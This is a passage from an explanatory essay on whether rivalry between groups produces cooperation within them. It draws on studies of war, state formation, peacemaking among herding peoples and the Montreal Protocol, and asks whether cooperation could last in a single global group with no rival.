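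Even so, most of the studies compare individuals within a society who suffered more or less, rather than groups that faced a rival with groups that didn't. Someone who has lost a house and livestock needs neighbours, whatever caused the loss. Alessandra Cassar and others found that people in rural Thailand affected by the 2004 tsunami were more trusting years later, though no rival group had caused the harm.

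Cooperation can also fall during a conflict. Antonio Silva and Ruth Mace measured donations in Belfast before, during and after riots between Catholics and Protestants. During the riots, people gave less to a neutral charity, to schools of the other religion and to schools of their own. Donations to both kinds of school recovered afterwards. The theory predicts that people will be more generous towards their own side when the threat is greatest, so this result is a problem for it, although donating to a school does not help a group win a riot.

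### How far does the cooperation reach?

The review by Bauer and others found some indication that war mainly strengthens cooperation within a person's own group. If so, this cooperation needn't lead to wider peace. In a separate study, Bauer and other researchers had people in Georgia and Sierra Leone divide rewards with others. Those who had been more affected by war as children or young adults shared more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders.

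Trust between workers in competing firms may extend beyond their colleagues. One reason to think so is that the usual survey question is whether *most people* can be trusted. However, people may think of their neighbours and colleagues when they answer, and someone who trusts strangers in general could still be hostile to a particular enemy.

Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 people from nine clans in four herding ethnic groups in Kenya about their norms and their willingness to cooperate. People were more willing to cooperate with strangers from groups whose norms resembled their own. The theory of selection between cultures predicts this, because norms that spread by helping a group succeed should favour cooperation among people who share them. Handley and Mathew note that the prediction doesn't require anyone to sacrifice their own interests, since people who break an established norm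 do worse.

The Kenyan study shows that cooperation there extends about as far as culture does. Competition between groups would explain this pattern, but so would other processes. Groups that trade and intermarry grow more alike, and their members also have good reasons to cooperate. Shared norms also make strangers easier to predict, which by itself helps people cooperate in a stag hunt.

Cooperating on a larger scale doesn't seem to make people more merciful or more brutal towards enemies. Basava (2025) studied 73 societies in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* and found little or no evidence that a society's size or centralisation was related to how indiscriminately it killed in war.

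If rivalry increases loyalty, leaders can strengthen that loyalty by making a rival seem dangerous, whether or not the rival is a real threat. West's *The evolutionary benefits of cooperation* gives the example of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the Party puts up posters of a monstrous enemy soldier to unite the population.

### Could generosity and hostility have evolved together?

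Parochial altruism combines sacrifice for one's own group with hostility towards outsiders. Each trait seems to put an individual at a disadvantage, because altruists give up resources that selfish companions keep, and people who are hostile to outsiders lose the chance to trade with them.

The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated how altruism and hostility towards outsiders could have evolved together. Each individual was either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Tolerant individuals benefited from peaceful dealings with other groups. Hostile ones made conflict more likely, but only those who were also altruistic would risk their lives in it. Groups with more of these fighters tended to win, and the winners' descendants replaced many of the losers.

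Under conditions that Choi and Bowles considered realistic for early humans, altruism and hostility could spread together, but neither could spread alone. Altruism spread through wars, which were too rare without hostility. Hostile individuals gave up trade, and gained nothing in return if altruism was absent. The simulated populations usually had either many parochial altruists and frequent wars, or many tolerant, selfish individuals and few wars. In peaceful periods, people traded because it benefited them, and didn't sacrifice themselves for anyone.

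The simulation shows that war could have produced altruism in people. Whether it did depends on how deadly early wars were. If brave people have 3% fewer children than their companions and nothing offsets this, their share of the population will fall from 90% to 10% in about 144 generations, or some 3,600 years. War must kill enough people, and favour brave groups strongly enough, to make up for the 3% disadvantage in every generation.

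Bowles estimated in 2009 that war caused about 14% of adult deaths among early hunter-gatherers. The average was roughly the same in ancient burial sites and in records of more recent hunter-gatherers, and he calculated that this was enough for altruism to spread even when it considerably reduced the altruist's own reproductive success. But the share of violent deaths at the burial sites ranged from zero at one in Niger to 46% at one in Nubia. Archaeologists may also be more likely to study and report sites with spectacular injuries, and they can't tell from an arrow wound whether the archer belonged to another group or the victim's own.

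Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined accounts of killings in 21 societies of mobile hunter-gatherers. More than half of the killings had a single killer, and almost two thirds resulted from accidents, quarrels between families, executions within the group or personal motives such as jealousy. They concluded that most were homicides and a minority were acts of war. Their sources describe recent peoples, many under pressure from states or settlers, so the findings may not represent conditions 20,000 years ago. Bowles's records of recent hunter-gatherers have the same weakness.

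Frequent war wouldn't prove that the fighters were altruists either. Among nomadic foragers, war mostly meant raids, and a raiding party that surprises a lone victim runs little risk. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* notes that models based on each raider's own interests have explained raiding by both foragers and chimpanzees. Selection between groups isn't needed to explain why raiders took part if they expected to gain land, food or status at little risk.

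### Horses, iron and empires

The evidence from the last few thousand years concerns states instead of genes. In 2013, Turchin, Thomas Currie and others simulated the growth of societies on a map of Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They assumed that the institutions that hold large societies together are a burden to maintain and survive only where war is intense. In the model, war intensified as chariots and cavalry spread, and was less intense in rugged country. The model explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, compared with 16% without the spread of military technology.

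This difference is striking because the model uses little more than terrain and the spread of weapons. But horses also carry messages, officials and goods, which makes a large state easier to govern in peacetime, so a map of where horses spread can't show which use mattered most.

The next tests compared war with rival explanations. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used Seshat, a databank of world history, to study 373 societies from 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The researchers measured each society's size, levels of hierarchy and sophistication of government, then tested which of 17 factors predicted these measures a century later, after allowing for what the society was already like. The factors included irrigation, trade, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and the researchers tried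 more than 100,000 combinations.

The theories based on farming and war received the most support, and the others received little. The best single predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry. The variety and sophistication of a society's military technology, the productivity of its farming and how long it had farmed also helped to predict all three measures.

However, the study measures war only indirectly, mainly through military technology, on the reasoning that people buy expensive armour and build walls when their neighbours threaten them. Turchin and colleagues report that this measure correlates very closely with a separate estimate of how intense warfare was. But they also describe it as measuring cooperative investment in defence. A society that cooperates well will build better walls, so the measure of rivalry may partly measure cooperation.

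Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this worry, which is that large and well-governed states were the source of better weapons. *Rise of the war machines* used the same databank to examine what drives military technology. World population, links between regions, ironworking and riding predicted it well, while a state's own population, territory and quality of government played no major role.

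### Is a large state a cooperative one?

In *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, the economist Oded Galor (2026) argues that Turchin's analysis in his 2025 book, *The Great Holocene Transformation*, does not measure cooperation. Size, taxation and centralised government may go with cooperation, but a ruler can also obtain them by force.

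Turchin's *Multilevel Selection II* supports his theory with an example that illustrates the problem. A duke would rather keep his province's taxes than send them to the king, and if most dukes secede, the king can't stop them all. Yet large kingdoms tend to defeat small ones, so the size of states depends on which pressure is stronger. In France, each was stronger at different times. The Romans organised Gaul into about 60 units based on tribal confederations and about 300 smaller units based on tribes. When the Carolingian empire collapsed in the ninth century, its territory broke up into kingdoms, then duchies, then counties, and in places into the lands around single castles. The Capetian kings later reunited France by subduing one castle after another and installing loyal men.

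This describes well how rivalry produced a large state, but a lord whose castle the king had just taken was not necessarily cooperating with him. The king's loyal followers may have cooperated with each other, and later generations may have benefited from internal peace, but we can't tell from the kingdom's size how much of it rested on loyalty and how much on fear.

Galor also points out that societies destroyed by war are less likely to have left records. Suppose war strengthens 50 societies and destroys another 50, and records survive for 45 of the strengthened societies and 10 of the destroyed ones. A historian relying on those records will find that war strengthened 45 of 55 societies, or 82%, when the true figure is 50%.

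His most serious objection is that cooperation may have led to war, rather than war to cooperation. Societies that could already cooperate were better able to fight, so they may have fought and won more often. Looking at wars a century earlier doesn't remove this problem, because a society that cooperates well in one century probably did so in the century before. *Rise of the war machines* doesn't settle it, since it tests the effect of a state's size and government, not of people's underlying willingness to cooperate.

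Galor proposes instead that this willingness came first and that farming shaped it. Patience and restraint spread where crops rewarded people who planted, stored and waited. War then strengthened cooperation in societies with these traits and broke up other societies. This would explain why some states collapse under attack while others unite, a difference that Turchin's theory attributes to earlier selection. But Galor has no direct measure of cooperation in ancient societies either, so his objections to Turchin's evidence are more convincing than his own theory.

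The idea of selection between societies also faces a conceptual objection. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that societies typically don't reproduce as groups, so the comparison with cells and bodies fails. A conquering kingdom doesn't have offspring in the way an animal does. This need not undermine Turchin's account, which requires only that some kinds of society spread at the expense of others, by conquest or imitation. But the objection does weaken any argument that nations must combine into single organisms as cells once did.

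In *Multilevel Selection in Cultural Macroevolution* (February 2026), Turchin reviewed the results of his book and concluded that the theory's main predictions have substantial support. According to Big Think, he has said that most archaeologists oppose the warfare theory because they don't like to think that war could have positive effects. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer the criticisms of the data. Much of the evidence also comes from one database, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, found eight works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which used Seshat. Mistakes in how Seshat's compilers coded the past would therefore affect most of this research.

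### Institutions that replace acquaintance

Turchin also co-authored a paper that gives war a less prominent place, *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the fact that people in a village can cooperate because they know each other. As farming intensifies, more people live close together and each person meets more strangers. They then need written rules, officials and courts to cooperate, because they can no longer rely on knowing each other.

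Their model predicts that as a society grows, its territory rises with population to the power of 5/6 and its institutional complexity with population to the power of 1/6. If the population becomes a million times larger, the territory should become 100,000 times larger and the institutions ten times more complex. Population density would also rise tenfold, so complexity increases in proportion to density. Data on hundreds of past societies fit these predictions.

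The model's fit supports the idea that institutions hold large societies together, but it doesn't show where they came from. People may have designed courts because they saw a need, or societies without courts may have lost wars to societies that had them. The model includes competition as a constraint, so it doesn't explain how societies would grow without rivals. It is compatible with Turchin's earlier work if institutions enable strangers to cooperate and war caused those institutions to spread.

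### Cause, selection or coincidence

Rivalry can clearly cause cooperation in the short run, when it rewards people for helping their group or makes them want to win. It is less clear whether an actual rival adds anything to the incentives, because a fixed target can have the same effect. The experiment on bacteria shows selection beyond reasonable doubt, but it also shows how easily selection fails when groups are too alike.

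It is plausible but unproven that competition between human societies has selected for cooperation within them. States have conquered and absorbed each other throughout recorded history, and the spread of cavalry and iron weapons predicts the growth of large states better than the alternatives that Turchin and colleagues tested. But war most directly selects for the ability to mobilise people, which a ruler can do with loyalty, pay or fear. The evidence that war made people innately altruistic is much weaker, because it depends on disputed death rates and on the assumption that early fighters took risks for others.

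A better historical test would use a threat that reached some societies and not others for reasons unrelated to how well they cooperated, such as a mountain pass that let cavalry into one valley but not the next. It would also need a measure of cooperation other than size. Records of how many men answered a call to arms, or of how much tax people paid when nobody was there to force them, would measure cooperation more directly.

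## Can cooperation extend to everyone if no rival is left?

Turchin argues in *Ultrasociety* that competition between groups fosters cooperation within them, while competition within groups destroys it. A single group that included everyone would face only competition within itself. If cooperation spread because cooperative groups did better than others, it would lose its main support in such a group.

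In the earlier example of two groups of ten, the share of cooperators rose from 50% to 55% in one generation because the more cooperative group grew faster. If the two groups merge into one group of 20 with ten cooperators, each defector has 4.5 offspring and each cooperator has 3.5. The next generation still has 80 members, but only 35 of them (44%) cooperate. After seven generations, the share falls to about 8%. In Price's equation, the term for differences between groups is now zero, which leaves only the cooperators' losses within the group.

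This applies only to cooperation that puts the cooperator at a disadvantage within the group. If helping others benefits the helper, because they return the favour or punish those who don't help, cooperation can survive without a rival. So the problem for a group that includes everyone is whether it can make cooperation benefit people who would otherwise be at a disadvantage for cooperating.

### When the outside threat fades

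In *War and peace and war*, Turchin (2014) argues that people cooperate most where they must band together against a common enemy, and that this cooperation built the Roman and Russian empires and the United States. He says that as an empire grows, the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, conflict replaces cooperation, and the empire breaks up.

As a country grows, most of its people also end up living farther from the enemy. Suppose people feel threatened only if they live within 25 kilometres of the border. In a square country, 75% of the land is that close if the country is 100 kilometres across, but only about 10% is if it is 1,000 kilometres across, and a country that covered the world would have no border.

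The Roman historian Sallust similarly thought that fear of Carthage had kept the Romans united, and that they turned on each other after destroying it in 146 BCE. The timing fits, since political killings began in Rome 13 years later and civil wars followed. But the same conquests had brought Rome enormous wealth and many slaves, which could have divided the Romans even if Carthage had survived. The western empire also lasted another six centuries, so any decay was slow. No empire can fully test the theory, because every empire has had neighbours.

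### Competition at every level except the top

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, describe competition and cooperation as nested inside each other. Competition between football teams gives the players on each team a reason to cooperate. A team does badly if its players compete with each other to score, but it may do well if it encourages them to compete to be the fittest. This pattern can repeat at larger and smaller scales. When rivalry inside a group becomes harmful, the group tends to lose to others with a healthier mix of competition and cooperation.

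A group that includes everyone cannot lose to a rival group, so harmful rivalry inside it could continue indefinitely. There would also be no other group to replace it if it failed. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine 100 ladders, each with a one in ten chance of falling. Tying them together makes each ladder steadier, but all 100 might then fall at once, which would practically never happen if they stood apart.

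They recommend allowing many small failures within a large system. Cities could each try their own policies and copy whatever works elsewhere. A world government could allow this too, so it need not give up competition. But competition between cities doesn't automatically make them cooperate. A city that saves money by dumping its sewage upstream of its neighbours may look successful, and others may copy it, so somebody still has to set the terms on which cities compete.

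### Gains that need no enemy

In *Nonzero* (2000), the American journalist Robert Wright made the best-known case that exchange widens cooperation. He describes the Shoshone of western North America, whose families mostly gathered food on their own. But when rabbits were plentiful, a dozen or more families would meet to drive them into a net too large for one family to use. Wright argues that new technology, especially for moving goods and information, keeps creating such opportunities, and that people gradually develop the communication and trust they need to take them.

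Suppose a merchant gains 10 by trading with an honest stranger and loses 30 to a dishonest one. The merchant should trade only if at least three quarters of strangers are honest. If a court can recover 20 of the 30, only half need to be honest. Courts, writing and money can let people trade with more strangers in this way, even if no one becomes kinder.

*Evolution, culture, and the possibility of peace* similarly argues that cultural advances shift relations between groups from war, which leaves the parties worse off in total, to trade, which leaves them better off. Trade requires people who have or want different things, and a group that included everyone would still contain many such people.

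Still, Wright thinks war has played a part, because outside threats have often pushed people into cooperating. Exchange also gives people less reason to protect things everyone shares. A fisherman who wants to sell his catch has a reason to treat his customers well, but not to leave fish in the sea for other fishermen.

A bolder argument, popular in some online discussions of AI, is that cooperators do better in nature than planners. After a rough allowance for size and speed, social insects and humans control an unusually large share of the world's living matter. Both can work with thousands or millions of others, and the insects can't plan at all. Supporters of the argument conclude that the future may belong to agents that cooperate rather than agents that seek power.

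Critics reply that every known system of cooperators, from the cells in a body to tribes and insect colonies, formed in competition with others and kept a boundary against them. Ants support this view, since many ant species fight wars that are often more severe than human ones, according to the anthropologist Glowacki in *The evolution of peace* (2024). Defenders point to partnerships between species, such as animals and their gut bacteria. These do cross a boundary, but the partners can still harm everyone else.

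The total weight of a species is also a poor measure of how well cooperation works for its members. Farmed poultry now outweigh all wild birds, but many spend their lives in cages.

### How neighbouring groups make peace

Glowacki studies how groups without a common government make peace. He defines peace as continuing, mostly friendly contact in which violence is rare and doesn't have to be held back by threats. A group that has no wars because it is isolated or dominated isn't at peace in this sense. The Semai of Malaysia are famous for their peacefulness, but one Semai man told an anthropologist that if the Semai had weapons, they would drive the Malays off their land.

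In small societies, a few young men can start a war by ambushing a neighbour. They may gain livestock or a reputation for bravery, but the neighbours may take revenge on anyone in their group. Glowacki treats this as a prisoner's dilemma between individuals, in which a raider can gain by breaking a peace that benefits nearly everyone. If a group has 200 young men and each has a 1% chance of starting a raid in a given year, the chance of a year without raids is only about 13%.

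Glowacki argues that lasting peace has several requirements:

- **Tolerance of strangers.** Chimpanzees rarely have it. Bonobos have more, but at one reserve, 34% of 92 meetings between groups involved physical aggression.
- **Something to gain from contact.** In the Solomon Islands, hostile groups kept truces because each badly wanted what the other had to offer.
- **Shared expectations.** If both groups have rules against violence, people can treat an attack as one man's offence instead of an act of war.
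- **Punishment of those who break the peace.** When about 150 young Daasanach men in Ethiopia planned an attack, the older age groups beat them with sticks until they gave it up.
- **A way to end conflicts.** The offenders' group may pay compensation, or prove that it wants peace by punishing its own members. Among the Curripaco of South America, one lineage executed a kinsman who had killed someone, to prevent a series of revenge killings.

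Leaders and outside mediators make peace more likely, but some of them also profit from war. Glowacki knew an elder who was famous among aid organisations as an advocate of peace. The elder sometimes urged his people to attack their neighbours soon after coming home from a peace meeting, and he eventually died leading a raid.

Events in 2011 show how easily peace can fail. That spring, an Ethiopian aid organisation brought together three herding peoples, the Daasanach, the Hamar and the Nyangatom, who agreed to make peace. In August, drought led the Daasanach and the Hamar to graze their animals near their shared border, where they traded and visited each other with little fear. At two meetings that month, they buried weapons, slaughtered sheep and promised to punish anyone who broke the peace.

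In early September, another meeting broke down over who owned the land, and young Hamar men picked up their rifles. On 17 September, a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man dead at a shared watering hole and escaped into the forest. The two peoples immediately separated their herds. A week later, five young Hamar men killed a Daasanach herder in revenge.

Trade, rituals, elders and government mediators were all present, but nobody caught the killer in time to prevent revenge. Better policing might not have been enough, because the dispute over land remained. The Daasanach were also fighting another people, the Turkana, that August, so they had a rival even during this brief peace.

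### Was peace the exception?

In *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, Imada and Mifune object that Glowacki's game leaves out the option of doing nothing. Glowacki replies that groups which avoid each other are neither at war nor at peace, and that people seldom leave their neighbours alone. Some islanders could realistically avoid their neighbours. In Polynesia before European contact, the most peaceful societies had fewer than 1,000 people and lived over 100 kilometres from the nearest other society. Avoidance would be much harder for people who share rivers, markets and an atmosphere.

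Sarah Mathew and Matthew Zefferman ask why groups that want peace need new norms, when they could drop the ones that reward war. Glowacki answers that raiding can benefit the raiders even if nobody praises them, and that chimpanzees raid without any norms. This is a good answer for ambushes but a weaker one for large battles, which people might not join without praise or punishment.

Glowacki thinks groups were exchanging stone by about 300,000 years ago, but that lasting peace became possible only in roughly the past 100,000 years, when people had institutions that could restrain raiders. The primatologist Richard Wrangham disputes this timing and thinks language was already good enough for peacemaking 300,000 years ago. Both rely on indirect evidence, since norms and speech don't leave fossils. If Glowacki is right, people traded for about 200,000 years without achieving a stable peace,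 which suggests that gains from exchange are not enough to produce one.

Wrangham also points out that two groups at peace can fight a third more effectively. The psychologist Thomas Zentall gives a modern example. Americans hated Germany and Japan during the Second World War but accepted them soon afterwards, probably because the Soviet Union had become a common threat. Glowacki agrees that peace and war draw on the same abilities. A society that can restrain its young men and make them keep a treaty can also organise them into an army.

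### Rules that outlast the fighting

Many small societies stopped fighting each other only after a state took control. In New Guinea, the Gebusi's very high rate of killing eventually fell to zero, and the Enga stopped fighting partly because they didn't want to lose the salt and steel axes that Australian officials brought. States also punished raiders and gave young men other ways to win status. But these states often used violence themselves and had much more power than their subjects, so the peace doesn't show that the two sides agreed to it as equals.

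The historian Morris (2012) argues in *Evolution of War* that violence in some parts of the world led to more effective governments, which then reduced violent deaths. He calls this a "paradox of violence". If this is right, competition can produce institutions that keep the peace among former enemies.

A rule can keep working without the rivalry that produced it. If the merged group grew to millions, a cooperator would give up 1 offspring and get back almost nothing, so a defector would gain about 1. Suppose the group catches one defector in five and imposes a penalty of 6. The average penalty for defecting is then 1.2, which is more than the gain, so everyone does better by cooperating. Members average 6 offspring each if everyone cooperates and 2 if nobody does, so each could give up 0.5 to support the police and still be far better off.

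It assumes that the police do their job. Hannes Rusch, another of Glowacki's commentators, argues that policing is itself a dilemma, because confronting armed raiders is dangerous and each person can hope that somebody else will do it. Rusch suggests that early groups may have relied on a "peacelord", a leader who balanced the urges of the young men against the interests of the group. Glowacki finds this plausible but says that very little is known about it.

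A peacelord with no rivals could be dangerous, because mistreated subjects would have no neighbouring ruler to flee to. The rules would therefore have to restrain the ruler too.

Rules also wear out. An animal's defences against cancer work even if it never meets a competitor, but harmful mutations would gradually ruin those defences if animals with weak ones left as many offspring as the others. Courts can decay similarly, as officials take bribes and offenders find loopholes. But people can notice a failing court and repair it without waiting for a society with better courts to conquer them.

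### Can foresight replace selection?

Selection finds a good arrangement by testing many and eliminating most of them. Suppose only one set of rules in 20 would hold a society together. If 100 societies each choose a set at random, about five will survive, and others can copy them. A single society that chooses at random has only a 5% chance of surviving.

Greater capability could solve a problem that the competition claim creates, because an agent that foresees which rules will work can adopt them without a society having to collapse first. But its foresight has to be very good. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 sets of rules are good, and that planners judge any set correctly 90% of the time. They will approve 45 of the good sets and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so a set they approve has only a 32% chance of working.

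Small trials can make up for much of the missing foresight. If the planners first test the approved rules in one province, and the test also gives the right answer 90% of the time, a set of rules that passes has an 81% chance of working. Planners who were right 99% of the time would reach 84% without a test. However, some rules can't be tested on a small scale. A province can try out a new court, but a trial there can't show whether every country would keep a promise to disarm.

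Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam are more sceptical of planning. They argue that a system can explicitly design only systems less complex than itself. Even a simple problem can have a huge number of possible solutions. An organisation that faces ten situations and has a different response for each can match them in 3,628,800 ways, but if it can test one response at a time, it needs at most 45 trials to match them all correctly. Trial and error is therefore very useful even to a good planner.

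Greater capability may not remove this difficulty. More capable agents could design better rules, but the agents bound by those rules would be as capable as the designers, and so also better at finding loopholes.

People have sometimes used foresight to reach a nearly universal agreement. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Countries agreed to limit these gases under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. These countries had no common rival. This is good evidence against the strict claim that cooperation always requires a rival group, although the countries that signed may owe their own cohesion to earlier wars.

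It was also a fairly easy case. A few companies made most of the gases, and they soon had substitutes. An agreement to give up weapons would be much harder, because a country that cheated could threaten all the others.

### What would still enforce the agreement?

Parties to an agreement can foresee its gains and still be tempted to break it. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries that stayed outside, and richer members helped poorer ones pay to phase the gases out. These measures gave countries reasons to join and stay that didn't depend on goodwill.

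The rest of the group can act as a rival to any member that breaks the rules. Suppose ten members trade with each other, and one can gain 20 by seizing a neighbour's land. Each of the other nine can stop trading with the offender, which makes the offender lose 3. If at least seven do so, the offender loses at least 21 and ends up worse off than if it had kept the peace. If only six do, it loses 18 and still gains overall. Each of the nine may prefer to leave the boycott to others, so the agreement may also need a penalty for members who keep trading with the offender. A boycott won't deter a member that has grown strong enough to do without the others.

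Software agents might instead rely on automatic deposits or a joint successor. Neither needs an outside enemy, though the problems of verification and control remain.

The members would also have to decide whether anyone may leave. A right to leave would limit how badly the group could treat its members and give them a way out if its rulers turned against them, but those who left could become rivals.
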